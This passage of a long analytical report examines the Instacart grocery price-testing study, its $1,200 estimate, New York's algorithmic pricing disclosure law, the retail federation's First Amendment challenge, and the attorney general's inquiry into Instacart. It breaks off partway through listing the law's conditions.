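The finding of "no meaningful effect" also depends on how large an effect the study could have detected. The researchers published no margins of error, but the North Canton results allow a rough estimate. Cart totals there typically differed from the average by about 2.5%. If the other stores were similar, comparing one half of the 193 volunteers with the other would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 1%, or about $175 a year on the grocery bill the researchers used. For a group of only 20 people, such as a small racial minority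 within the sample, the difference would have to be about 1.7%, or nearly $300 a year. For past use, which could be compared among perhaps 90 volunteers at the two Targets, it would have to be about 1.5%.

The tests would almost certainly have detected a system that showed its highest totals to the richer half of the volunteers and its lowest to the poorer half, but they could easily have missed one that added half a percent.

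The study could also have missed personalized pricing based on data that the survey did not collect, such as past purchases of a particular product. Some volunteers opened new accounts for the study, so Instacart had little history it could have used to set their prices. The study does not contradict Instacart's denial that it used such data.

Brian Albrecht, an economist who has worked on the theory of price discrimination, writes in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* (2025) that the study found randomized A/B testing, which compares two versions of something on different customers. The study found no personalized pricing, and he is right to object when people use it as evidence of that. But the claim that the testing was randomized comes from Instacart. The volunteers' screenshots are consistent with random assignment, and also with a system that sorted people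 by something the survey did not ask about.

### The $1,200 estimate

The study's best-known figure, $1,200 a year for a household of four, is based on Instacart's website estimate that groceries cost $363 per person per month. That comes to $17,424 a year for the household, and 7% of that is $1,220, which the researchers rounded down. Using the 6.3% average from the published totals would give about $1,090.

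The figure of roughly $1,200 is the difference in yearly spending between a household that gets the highest total on every order and one that always gets the lowest. The researchers accurately call this a "cost swing" in their summary, but elsewhere in the study they write that a household exposed to average price differences will spend roughly an extra $1,200. Lindsay Owens, the head of Groundwork Collaborative and a co-author of the study, told Fox Business that a family could be paying that much extra without knowing it. The amount is "extra" only in comparison with what a household would spend if it always got the lowest price.

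If Instacart assigned prices at random, there may be no shopper who consistently gets the higher prices. Suppose two households each place one order a week, worth about $335, and the highest total for that order is 7%, or about $23, more than the lowest. If a separate coin toss decides which of the two totals each household gets each week, both can expect to pay about $610 a year more than if they always got the lowest total. But because each will get the lowest total in some weeks and the highest in others, their yearly spending will differ by only about $95 on average.

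The average gap between the two households grows if customers stay in one group for longer. If a coin toss assigned each household to a group every three months, the two would end the year about $330 apart on average. The full $1,220 gap would be possible if households kept the same group all year, but random assignment makes it very unlikely unless Instacart rarely reassigned customers. The true figure is unknown because Instacart has not disclosed how long customers stayed in a group.

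Instacart called the estimate "statistically indefensible" and said it came from "a single, atypical basket." The researchers used two shopping lists, one for each chain, but the lists were nearly the same. Both were heavy on crackers, cereal and snack bars, and neither had milk, sliced bread or fresh meat. The researchers do not explain in the study how they chose the products. If retailers tested packaged foods more often than the rest of the store, the 7% estimate is too high for a normal week's shopping. Instacart has the data to calculate a better figure but did not offer one in its rebuttal.

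The estimate also assumes that a household buys all its groceries on Instacart, from stores that are running tests. Instacart says only ten of its retail partners ran them. Gardner and Gedye reply that these partners make up a large share of the American grocery market, which is a fair response to the small number of partners but doesn't address the assumption that a household never shops anywhere else. The study also describes the household in a note as four adults, who would presumably eat more than two parents and two small children would.

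### The missing standard price

Whether the tests cost anyone money depends on the price customers would have seen without them. Instacart calls this the standard price and told the researchers that most customers see it, but it has not published the standard prices of the products in the study. The researchers recorded only the prices the app displayed, so they could not work out the standard prices from shelf prices.

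The share of volunteers who saw each price may indicate which price was standard. In North Canton, 24% saw the store-brand pasta at $1.19 and 13% saw it at $1.43, which leaves about 63% at $1.39. If $1.39 was the standard price, the test raised the price by 4 cents for some people and cut it by 20 cents for others. In Seattle, most volunteers saw the highest price for Wheat Thins, $4.89. If that was the standard price, the test only lowered the price.

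Instacart's description fits the totals for whole carts less well. At the Saint Paul Target, no more than half of the volunteers had the same total. Most of them could have seen the standard price on any one product, but at most half can have seen it on every product. A shopper can pay the standard price for most of her groceries and still be in the experiment.

Albrecht argues that a world in which everyone pays the lowest price is not a plausible comparison, because a store that stopped testing would not necessarily charge its lowest test price. This is a good objection to the $1,200 estimate. He also makes the bolder claim that shoppers are better off when prices vary at random around an average than with a stable price at that average.

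The reasoning is standard economics. Suppose a shopper buys ten cups of yogurt when the price is $1.00, twelve when it is 90 cents and eight when it is $1.10. When the price drops, she saves 10 cents on each of the ten cups she would have bought anyway, and the two extra cups are worth slightly more to her than they cost, so she gains about $1.10. When the price rises, she pays 10 cents more on each of eight cups and gives up two that she valued at slightly over a dollar, so she loses about 90 cents. Over the two trips, she gains about 20 cents compared with paying $1.00 both times.

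The benefit is small and depends on conditions that the tests may not meet. The average price has to stay the same, but a test is meant to find a new price for everyone, which may be higher. The shopper also has to be able to buy more when the price is low, so a parent who needs one carton of eggs a week, whatever it costs, gains nothing from the variation. Albrecht acknowledges that the argument leaves out any dislike of risk. For a family on a tight budget, predictable prices can be worth more than 20 cents of yogurt, and this concern was a large part of the original complaint.

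### The volunteers and the campaign

The researchers concede that their volunteers were not representative of the United States. Many were Consumer Reports members who had joined its earlier projects, and all of them could manage a video call and upload screenshots. This is a serious problem only if Instacart's claim to assign prices at random is false. With random assignment, any group of customers at a store should see roughly the same mixture of prices. If the company instead sets prices by customers' characteristics, an unusual group of volunteers might see unusual prices, and the shares the study reports would not apply to other customers.

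The organizations behind the study also wanted companies to change their practices. One of its four authors, Angel Han, runs Consumer Reports' Make the Price Right campaign, and the study ends by calling on policymakers to intervene if companies do not change. Consumer Reports' petition *Groceries* (2025) asked people to sign a demand for an investigation of Instacart. Advocacy groups can still collect accurate prices, and Instacart confirmed the study's main point. It acknowledged that it had shown customers different prices for the same item at the same store, though it disputed the study's interpretation and annual cost figure.

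The campaign is more evident in how Gardner and Gedye have presented the numbers. In their February 2026 slides, they list among the study's main findings that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. They also use the figure to answer Instacart's claim that most customers see the standard price. But the 92% comes from the Seattle test alone, where 36 of 39 people had a total above the lowest, and none of them paid anything. In Saint Paul, about a quarter of the volunteers had the lowest total. The figure also doesn't answer Instacart's claim, because the standard price need not be the lowest.

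## What New York's disclosure law requires

New York's Disclosure Act requires a store to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price, but it does not limit how much prices can differ between shoppers. A store that makes this disclosure may charge one customer $3.99 for a carton of eggs and another $4.79, and may study their past purchases to decide who pays more. The statute, section 349-a of the General Business Law, is about two pages long, and most of the argument over it concerns a few short definitions and one sentence in capital letters.

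### The definitions

The New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025), which gives the text of the law, defines an *algorithm* as an automated computation that "uses a set of rules to define a sequence of operations." The definition doesn't require AI, so a spreadsheet formula that takes 10% off for anyone who hasn't ordered in 60 days would qualify.

*Personal data* is any data that identifies a specific consumer or device, or that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly," with one. A home address counts, and so does a list of past purchases tied to a loyalty card, because the data does not have to be secret or sensitive. The definition excludes location data that taxis and ride-hailing companies use solely to calculate a fare from the length and duration of a passenger's trip, but it has no similar exclusion for grocery delivery.

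The law defines *dynamic pricing* as "pricing that fluctuates dependent on conditions," but does not list the conditions or specify how often a price must change. The conditions have to include more than supply and demand for the law to work, because a personalized price varies with the customer rather than the market.

*Personalized algorithmic pricing* is dynamic pricing set by an algorithm that uses personal data. A price that lacks any one of these elements needs no notice. A shopkeeper who takes a dollar off for a regular customer uses what he knows about her, but no algorithm. Software that raises the price of every umbrella when it rains uses no personal data. Software that offers a lower price to people who left an umbrella in their online cart uses both an algorithm and personal data, so the seller has to disclose it.

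### The notice

The duty falls on any person or company based or doing business in New York that sets the price of a specific good or service this way and shows it to a consumer in the state "using personal data specific to such consumer." A consumer is someone buying for personal, family or household use, so a restaurant ordering supplies is not covered. The seller must include these exact words:

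"THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA"

The notice must appear in the same medium as the price, on or near it and at the same time, in lettering the average consumer can easily see and understand. Every display of such a price needs the notice, so a paragraph in the terms of service would not be enough. The National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the law, lists the places where an online store would have to put the notice: product pages, search results, suggested products, the shopping cart and advertisements on other companies' websites.

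The seller does not have to disclose which data it used, where it got the data or what the price would have been without it. The law also does not give shoppers a right to keep their data out of the calculation or to buy at the price a stranger would see.

The law exempts insurers, as well as banks and other financial institutions covered by certain federal and state financial laws. It also exempts a price offered to an existing subscriber if it is lower than the price in the subscription contract. For example, a meal-kit company could use a subscriber's order history to offer her a $60 box for $50 without posting the notice. The law has no general exemption for discounts, so a grocer that used order history to send a coupon to a customer without a subscription could not rely on this exemption.

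### From complaint to penalty

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Shoppers can't sue under it, but they can report a company. The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* describes a consumer alert in which James pointed New Yorkers to her office's online complaint system. But complaints are an unreliable way to find violations, because a shopper who sees no notice can't tell whether the store is hiding its use of her data or isn't using any.

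Once the attorney general has reason to believe that a company is violating the law, she must send it a cease-and-desist letter. In the letter, she names the alleged violations, explains how to correct them and sets a deadline. The law doesn't specify how long the company gets.

If the company continues to violate the law after the deadline, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, with at least five days' notice to the company. She does not have to prove that anyone was injured, so the uncertainty over how much Instacart's price tests cost families would not prevent the state from winning, if the Act covers such tests. The court can also impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation.

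If a company adds the notice before the deadline, the attorney general has no basis to sue under the Act, so companies have less incentive to comply before they receive a letter. A company that ignores the letter faces a larger risk, because the penalty clause covers any violation that the court finds "has occurred." A court might read this to include violations from before the letter, though the text doesn't make this clear.

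The law also does not define what counts as one violation. Suppose a grocer ignores the letter and, for 30 days after the deadline, shows 10,000 New Yorkers personalized prices for 20 products without the notice. Each customer sees each price five times during the month. The maximum penalty depends on how the court counts:

| One violation for each | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing program | 1 | $1,000 |
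| Product | 20 | $20,000 |
| Day | 30 | $30,000 |
| Customer | 10,000 | $10 million |
| Product shown to a customer | 200,000 | $200 million |
| Display of a price | 1,000,000 | $1 billion |

The law's wording gives some support to the larger counts, because the duty applies to each "statement, display, image, offer or announcement" of a personalized price. But $1,000 is a maximum, and a judge who counted every display could impose a few cents for each. Until a court rules on how to count violations, neither the state nor a company can predict the total penalty in a case with much confidence.

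A seller that posts the notice the Act requires could still break other New York laws. The National Retail Federation points out that the state already prohibits discriminatory pricing, price gouging and unfair business practices.

### How the law came into force

Governor Kathy Hochul's administration included the disclosure rule in its proposed budget for fiscal year 2026. LexBlog identifies two separate bills, A6765 and S7033, with the same contents. The National Law Review reports that the state's budget division objected that surveillance pricing kept consumers from comparing prices and budgeting. The rule became law on May 9, 2025, as part of a much larger budget bill.

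Supporters relied on a January 2025 staff study by the Federal Trade Commission, which described tools that companies can use to set prices for individuals. In one example, a company identifies a shopper as a new parent and shows her more expensive baby thermometers. Retailers complained that the study discussed what companies could do, not what they had done, and that the legislature had held no substantive hearings.

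On July 2, six days before the law's effective date, the National Retail Federation sued James in federal court in Manhattan. The federation argued in its complaint that having to express a "misleading and controverted government-scripted opinion" violated the First Amendment (National Retail Federation, 2025). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued.

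James agreed to wait until 30 days after the court ruled on that request to enforce the law, and not to pursue violations from before then. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit on October 8, so the 30 days ended on Friday, November 7. James announced that the law had taken effect on Monday, November 10, and Kelley Drye's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* gives the same date. Instacart stopped its item price tests on December 22, so under this agreement the state could pursue only about the last six weeks of the tests.

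### The test for compelled disclosures

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, but courts give businesses less protection when they are selling something. A law that restricts commercial speech must normally pass *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial government interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

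Courts apply an easier test when a law makes a business disclose facts about what it sells. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Those clients would still have owed court costs, and the Court allowed Ohio to make him disclose that. The Court reasoned that commercial speech deserves protection mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding facts.

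Under the *Zauderer* test, the disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the seller's own goods or services. If it is, a court will uphold the law as long as it is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

Rakoff found that New York's notice met the first part. He reasoned that the notice is factual because a seller has to post it only when it is true. The federation compared it to California's warning that the weedkiller glyphosate was "known" to cause cancer. A federal appeals court had rejected that warning because "known" had a special legal meaning that ordinary shoppers would not recognize, and because most of the scientific evidence was against the claim. Rakoff replied that the federation had not identified any word in New York's notice whose legal meaning conflicted with its ordinary one. He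 called the federation's predictions about how shoppers would react "entirely speculative."

Rakoff also found the notice uncontroversial. People may disagree about algorithmic pricing, but a store takes no side by saying it uses the practice. He noted that the federal appeals court for New York had applied *Zauderer* to a law on a far more heated subject, which required employers to tell workers about their rights concerning reproductive health decisions.

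On the second part of the test, Rakoff accepted the state's interest in informing shoppers about the terms of a sale, including the price. The federation relied on a 1996 decision against a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. The appeals court held in that case that consumer curiosity alone could not justify a label about a production method with no discernible effect on the milk. The comparison was weak because an algorithm that sets the price affects what the shopper gets for her money.

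The federation also argued that the notice would take up valuable screen space. Rakoff answered that it is one sentence, in any font that is easy to see, and that retailers can add whatever explanation they like. As for the exemptions, a disclosure law does not have to solve a whole problem at once, and banks and insurers already have their own regulators.

### The appeal

On October 31, 2025, the National Retail Federation appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Its best argument is procedural. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit at the outset must accept the plaintiff's plausible factual claims, and the federation says whether a notice misleads people is a question of fact. In *Zauderer* itself, the Supreme Court recognized that a literally true advertisement could mislead customers. Rakoff also dismissed the case without letting the federation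 file an improved complaint, and he didn't explain why.

The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) answers that judges routinely decide which constitutional test applies at this stage, especially when both sides agree on what a law requires. James's office adds that the federation never asked Rakoff to let it amend its complaint, and that the law would survive even intermediate scrutiny.

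The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States*) and the Washington Legal Foundation (*National Retail Federation v. James*, 2026) filed briefs supporting the retailers. The foundation called the notice a "large and ominous disclaimer." EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, urged the court to uphold the law.

MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law* reported, after the state filed its brief in February 2026, that the court had not set a date for oral argument. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. The law remains in force because the federation did not appeal the denial of its request for a preliminary injunction. The federation wants the Second Circuit to send the case back to Rakoff, or at least let it amend its complaint, and has not asked for the law to be struck down now. A victory would therefore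 lead first to more litigation.

Two other rulings in 2026 indicate where the Disclosure Act is safer and where it might be vulnerable. In August, the Second Circuit struck down a New York City law that made DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats give restaurants their customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and orders. According to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026), the court objected that the companies had to disclose information about their customers, not just their own services. The pricing notice differs in ways that help the state, because it concerns the seller's own conduct and goes only to the customer whose data the seller used.

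The second ruling concerned a state restriction on software that recommends rents to landlords. In September, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked one provision (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, though she called the decision a "close call." The Disclosure Act requires a statement rather than restricting a pricing practice, so there is a stronger case for judging it under the easier *Zauderer* test. The proposed One Fair Price Act, which would prohibit most personalized pricing, could face intermediate scrutiny.

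### Whether the notice helps shoppers

Retailers say the notice will mislead shoppers in two ways. First, people will assume the store used sensitive information, such as medical records or Social Security numbers, when it may have used only their past purchases from that store. The National Retail Federation cites the Oxford English Dictionary's note that "personal data" now refers especially to confidential information about a person's finances or medical history. James's office cites Black's Law Dictionary, whose definition is closer to the statute's. Ordinary shoppers are more likely to understand the term in the Oxford sense, but the state reasonably doubts that anyone would think a store had consulted medical records to price a set of grilling tools.

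The second is that people will assume the store raised the price. Four small businesses, including sellers of bug spray and backpacks, told Rakoff that they had never used customer data to raise prices. Retailers often use it to offer discounts. In the federation's example, a department store that needs to clear out a shoe cuts the price for customers who put a pair in their cart and didn't buy it. The store would have to put the same notice beside that discount as beside a price increase.

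Supporters' descriptions of the law make the second worry harder to dismiss. EPIC presents it as a transparency rule for surveillance pricing, which it describes as using personal data to find the most each person would pay. The New York Attorney General writes that retailers often set individual prices by "perceived willingness to pay," but also argues that the notice does not imply this. Shoppers who have heard the public case for the law could easily read the notice as a warning that they are being overcharged.

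There is less evidence than either side suggests on whether personalized pricing helps or hurts shoppers overall. The federation cites research on airline tickets and restaurant delivery that found benefits from dynamic pricing. Those studies concern prices that change over time, so they are weak evidence about prices based on personal data. A 2018 background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, is more relevant. It describes personalized pricing as typically good for competition and often good for consumers. But as Rakoff observed, some consumers can pay higher prices even if consumers benefit on average.

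James's office gives two examples of harm. Target's app reportedly showed higher prices to people who browsed it inside a Target store, and the office says the travel site Orbitz charged Mac users more for hotel rooms. In the BBC headline the office cites, however, Orbitz offered Mac users more expensive hotels, which differs from charging them more for the same room. The office also cites the Instacart study, though the study found no evidence of personalized pricing.

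Another possible criticism is that the notice gives shoppers too little information. James's office told the appeals court that the wording reveals neither what kind of data the algorithm used nor how it calculated the price. This helps the state's legal case, since a notice can't easily be false about things it doesn't mention, but it also makes the notice less useful to shoppers. The office says, in a passage quoted by MediaPost, that the notice lets consumers "investigate and identify whether they are being charged fairly." To do that, a shopper would need to know what someone else was paying. The notice doesn't include that price, though it does give her a reason to ask a friend or check another store.

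The federation suggests requiring a notice only when a company uses certain kinds of data to raise a price. That would spare the shoe store, and customers might pay more attention to a warning they saw less often. But the state would have to decide what counts as raising a price, since a seller can set a high list price and give most customers personal discounts. A more useful notice might name the main data used and show the price the store would offer a customer it knew nothing about. That notice would be longer, and a court might find it more burdensome than a single sentence.

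A company can also avoid the notice by not using personal data to set prices. The federation leaves out this option when it says its members must either post the notice or give up the New York market. If retailers are right that the notice drives customers away, some companies will probably stop using personal data to set prices, which would affect even shoppers who never read the notice. People who object to personalized pricing would welcome that change, but some shoppers could lose their discounts.

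The lawsuit has not established how shoppers respond to the notice. The federation gave Rakoff statements from business owners who feared losing customers, but he gave the statements no weight because the owners had no personal knowledge of how customers would react. The federation now says it could produce consumer surveys if the case continues. A randomized experiment would be better evidence. In a state without such a law, a retailer could show the notice to half of its customers, compare what the two groups bought, and ask what they thought the notice meant. In New York, the retailer could not legally omit the notice from personalized prices shown to the other half.

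## The attorney general's request and Instacart's answer

Instacart had already stopped the price tests that prompted James's letter when she sent it. On December 22, 2025, the company announced that it was immediately ending all item price tests on its platform and that retailers could no longer use Eversight's software to run them there. The company said that two families ordering the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices.

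Instacart kept several other practices that can lead two families to pay different amounts for the same eggs. Retailers can still charge different prices at different locations, both on the app and in their stores. Instacart also still offers promotions, discounts and marketing incentives, including those that brands and retailers pay for, and connects stores' loyalty programs to the app.

It is less clear whether the change applies to retailers' own online shops that run on Instacart's software. Most of the December announcement concerns tests "on Instacart" or "on our platform," which might not include those shops. But Instacart also wrote that it "will not support any item price testing services," which, read literally, includes tests in those shops.

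Instacart attributed its decision to customers' reactions. It wrote that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" and left people questioning the prices they saw while they were working hard to stretch their grocery budgets. It did not concede that the tests were unlawful, and it complained of "misconceptions and misinformation" in the coverage. Its announcement does not mention New York's law or any regulator. Consumer Reports noted that the decision followed several moves by lawmakers and regulators, including a reported federal investigation. Public anger and government pressure grew over the same two weeks, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

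Instacart made this change voluntarily, and no court order or settlement prevents it from resuming the tests. Resuming them quietly would be legally risky because New York's general consumer protection law prohibits deceptive business practices. The state would probably find it easier to challenge a broken public promise about prices than the original tests.

### What the state asked for

On January 8, 2026, Ryan Galisewski, an assistant attorney general in James's office, sent the state's letter to Instacart's chief executive, Chris Rogers, and general counsel, Morgan Fong. He gave the company until January 29 to respond. Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"* (2026) describes his requests in detail.

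Galisewski asked for Instacart's pricing agreements with eight retailers: Aldi, Best Buy, Costco, Key Food, ShopRite, Stop & Shop, Target and Wegmans. He also asked for its agreements with six brands: Coca-Cola, Frito-Lay, Hormel Foods, Nabisco, Oscar Mayer and Pepsi. The names come from MediaPost's *New York AG Questions Instacart Over Pricing*. Being named does not mean that a company tested prices. The eight retailers seem to be a selection of chains with stores in New York. Safeway, where three of the study's five tests took place, has no stores in the state and is not on the list. Best Buy mainly sells electronics, so the state's interest extends beyond groceries.

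The state wanted the contract terms on prices, markups, discounts, loyalty programs and the use of Eversight or Caper Carts. These terms matter because the Disclosure Act requires a notice from whoever sets a personalized price and shows it to the customer. If a grocer chose its own test prices, Instacart could argue that it only displayed them. That argument would be weaker if the contract left the choice to Instacart's software.

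Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart, so Instacart may have no agreement with Target to hand over. The lack of one could help the state, because Instacart would have difficulty claiming that Target had set the marked-up prices on the app.

Brands pay for many of a grocer's discounts, though they do not usually set its prices. Nabisco may be on the list because it makes Wheat Thins and Premium saltines, two of the products whose prices attracted attention in the study.

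Galisewski also wanted the earlier version of any agreement that Instacart had changed around the time of its December 22 announcement. The old terms would show what a partner was allowed to do during the six weeks when the Act was in force and the tests were still running. The state could compare them with the new terms to see whether the partner had stopped testing or had only switched from testing prices to testing promotions.

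Galisewski also asked for a description of every price experiment, including when it ran, how Instacart selected customers and assigned them to groups, what it varied, whether it used customer data, and how the experiment affected the totals people paid. The dates would separate the tests the state can pursue from those that ended before November 10. The method of assignment is central because the Act applies only if personal data helped to set the price.

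The state listed the sale price, the discount and the "original" price among the things that an experiment might vary. It may have included the "original" price because the study's volunteers saw conflicting crossed-out prices. A different crossed-out price does not change what the customer pays, so it is a poor fit for the Disclosure Act. Instacart's answer could still support a separate claim that the company had advertised false discounts.

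The effect on totals could matter if a judge had to set a penalty. Instacart's records could also supply the standard prices that the researchers lacked.

The attorney general also asked about Instacart's tools, including whether personal data influences any pricing decisions. Eversight is an obvious subject because its software ran the tests. Caper Carts extend the inquiry into physical stores. The notice must appear in the same medium as the price, so any personalized offer on a cart that needs a notice must show it on the cart's screen, not just on Instacart's website.

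Finally, the attorney general demanded screenshots of the website and the app showing how prices, discounts and disclosures appear, from the first price a customer sees to the end of the transaction. The screenshots would show which price displays had a notice, and they could affect the size of a penalty if a court counted each display as a violation. But the state would need images or records from November and December to prove what customers saw then, because Instacart could have changed its screens since.

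### The disclosure page

Instacart had posted the notice that the Act requires, but not beside its prices. Some retailers' front pages on Instacart linked in fine print to a separate page, which contained the required disclosure and Instacart's explanation of randomized tests, fees and incentives.

Galisewski wrote that this did not appear to be "clear and conspicuous," as the Act requires, and that other pages, including pages that displayed prices, had no disclosure at all. A customer could choose a store, open the egg category, compare several cartons and put one in her cart without seeing the notice. To find it, she would have had to notice the link on the store's front page and open it.

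If any of the prices needed a notice, the state is very likely right that Instacart's was in the wrong place. According to Proskauer, the factors regulators typically consider when judging a disclosure include how close it is to the claim, how large it is and whether the customer has to scroll or click to reach it. Instacart's notice was on a different page from the prices, behind a link in small type.

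The page also creates a problem for Instacart's defense. The required sentence begins "THIS PRICE," but the page covered the whole store, so a customer could not tell which of her prices it described. If chance alone decided which customers saw eggs at $4.79, the sentence was false about the eggs. If the company used a customer's address to calculate her delivery fee, the sentence may have been true of the fee, but it should have appeared beside the fee. Still, posting the notice was not an admission that the Act applied to the tests, since a company may reasonably be cautious about a new law.

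The state's second concern was that Instacart's partners might keep running tests. According to DWT's *Stay ADvised* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the state noted that Instacart had acknowledged that retailers and brands could still test promotions and discounts on its platform.

The concern about brands' offers may be the stronger of the two. Instacart denies that personal data affected item prices, but it acknowledges that brands may use data about shoppers' behavior to shape their offers. In a case about those offers, the state would not have to show that a random draw used personal data. The Act also has no general exemption for discounts.

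Instacart might argue that the exemption for existing subscribers covers offers to members of Instacart+, its paid membership program. But that exemption covers only prices below those in the subscription contract, and a membership contract would normally set the price of membership and perhaps delivery, not the prices of groceries.

### A request for information

News reports and law firms have called the January letter a request, a demand and an inquiry. What matters legally is whether Instacart had to answer it and whether it allowed the state to sue. Three kinds of document could have come from James's office at this stage:

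| Document | What it does | If the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Asks for records and explanations | The state can follow up with a subpoena |
| Subpoena | Orders the company to produce records or testimony | The state can ask a court to enforce it |
| Cease-and-desist letter under the Disclosure Act | Names violations, explains how to correct them and sets a deadline | The state can sue for an injunction and penalties |

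The January 8 letter was a request for information. DWT calls it a "formal information request," and Subscription Insider uses the stronger term "document demand" but does not describe a subpoena. The letter also does not appear to be the cease-and-desist letter that the Act requires. Galisewski raised concerns and asked questions, and the January 29 deadline was for answers, not for correcting a violation. Proskauer likewise treats the letter as an early sign of interest in enforcement and describes the cease-and-desist letter as a separate step required before a lawsuit.

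James therefore could not sue Instacart under the Act based on this letter, and missing the January 29 deadline would not in itself have violated the Act. Instacart still had good reason to respond, because New York law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas when she investigates fraud or deceptive business practices, and a company that ignores a request is likely to receive one.

Instacart ended the item price tests before it received any letter. If James now sent a cease-and-desist letter about them, Instacart would have nothing left to correct, and she probably could not seek penalties under the Act even if the tests had violated it for six weeks.

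She would have a better chance with practices that continued after December 22, such as personalized promotions and fees based on a customer's address. But Instacart could avoid a suit over those by putting the notice beside the affected prices before the deadline. The state would then get better disclosure but no money. To penalize the company for the old tests, the state would probably have to rely on a different law.

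### Instacart's reply and other reactions

An Instacart spokesperson said the same day that the company believed it was "in full compliance" with the Act and looked forward to answering the attorney general's questions and clearing up "any misunderstandings about our prior and current practices." MediaPost also quoted the spokesperson as saying the tests "were not personalized or surveillance pricing" and that Instacart had "never used personal, demographic, or behavioral data to set online item prices."

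The spokesperson did not explain why the company considered itself compliant. Instacart could argue that none of its item prices needed a notice because none depended on personal data. Whether that defense works depends on how the tests worked and how a court reads the Act. The company could also argue that the page behind the fine-print link was notice enough, but that is hard to reconcile with the requirement to put the notice on or near each price.

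Instacart's denial covers only "online item prices", not delivery fees, coupons or offers on the screen of a Caper Cart. Even if the denial is true, the state could still have a case about those.

In a statement on the day of the letter, Consumer Reports described AI-driven experiments on "unsuspecting shoppers." The description is fair, since Instacart had told retailers on its product page that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment.

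Other critics went further than the state. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Applauds New York AG for Investigating Instacart* (2026), Pat Garofalo, the advocacy group's director of state and local policy, accused big corporations of "cheating Americans out of fair and predictable pricing." James had said the experiments raised "serious concerns" and that she would "not hesitate to take action," Godoy reported. But her office was still asking how the tests worked, and the study did not establish that Instacart had cheated anyone.

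Lawyers who advise other companies studied the letter to see how the state might interpret the Act. Proskauer concluded that regulators might take a broad view of which prices need a notice and where the notice must appear. It suggested that some businesses might reduce their legal risk by making offers to larger groups of customers instead of individuals. DWT advised companies in New York to check whether any variation in their prices could count as personalized, and whether their notices were prominent wherever prices appeared.

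Subscription Insider warned its readers that the state might ask for their records of price tests too, and that the records would have to make sense to an outsider. A company that assigns prices at random would benefit from keeping a clear record of each assignment and of the data its software used. It could then prove that its prices are random, which Instacart has so far only asserted in public about its own.

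### The inquiry since January

Neither James nor Instacart appears to have published the answers due on January 29. Little can be inferred from this, because New York's public records law allows the state to withhold documents whose release would interfere with an investigation.

Instacart does not name the New York pricing inquiry in the note on legal matters in its annual report for 2025, which it issued after James sent her letter, or in the corresponding note in *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter that ended on June 30, 2026. The note in the annual report describes disputes over whether the workers who collect and deliver groceries are employees, and a $60 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over marketing and the Instacart+ program. In both notes, Instacart includes "pricing, and fees" in a long list of subjects on which it regularly faces consumer protection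 claims, and states that it does not expect these matters to have a material adverse effect on its business.

Companies generally describe a legal matter individually in these notes when they consider it material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions. Instacart had revenue of just over $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so even a penalty of several million dollars might not qualify. The omission suggests that Instacart did not expect the inquiry to be very costly, but it does not show that the inquiry had ended.

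Instacart does not disclose how much, if any, of the money it has set aside for legal and regulatory matters is for New York. The total fell from $158 million at the end of 2025 to $87 million at the end of June 2026, and the payment to the Federal Trade Commission accounts for $60 million of that drop. The company records a liability only when a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. Both conditions would be hard to meet in an inquiry in which the state has not yet formally alleged a violation.

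James was also seeking a stronger law. On March 16, 2026, she endorsed a ban on surveillance pricing, a practice she described as "not innovation, it's exploitation," according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Attorney General Endorses Ban on Prices Set by Algorithm* (2026).

By late October, Instacart faced a new federal inquiry and a possible change of owner. Newsweek reporter Faye James (2026) reported in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the Federal Trade Commission had ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain how they set prices. DoorDash, a rival delivery company, had offered about $17 billion for Instacart. The deal still needed shareholder and regulatory approval, and Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reported that antitrust observers expected significant scrutiny.

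A sale of Instacart would not necessarily end New York's inquiry. Castro (2026) reports in *Mamdani warns DoorDash-Instacart deal could raise prices* that the companies plan to keep the Instacart brand and app. James could still ask how the app sets prices and where it displays the notice, and the new owner would have to deal with any violation she found.

As of October 29, 2026, the date of the latest of these reports, there is no public sign that the New York inquiry has led to a cease-and-desist letter, a lawsuit or a settlement, or been closed. The attorney general can end an investigation without announcing it, so the inquiry may still be open or may already be over.

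## Whether the disclosure law reaches randomized price tests

The Disclosure Act probably does not require a notice beside a price that software assigns purely by chance. But software that tests prices on individual shoppers normally has to record which price each shopper saw, which it does by linking the price to an account or a device. The hardest legal question about Instacart's tests is whether this linking amounts to setting a price with personal data, and no court appears to have decided it. Law firms' published readings of the Act are short and mostly warn clients that its definitions are broad, so on many points the arguments for each side have to come from the wording of the statute.

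### The conditions

The Act requires a notice only when all of these are true:

- A company doing business in New York sets the price of a specific good or service.
- The price fluctuates "dependent on conditions."
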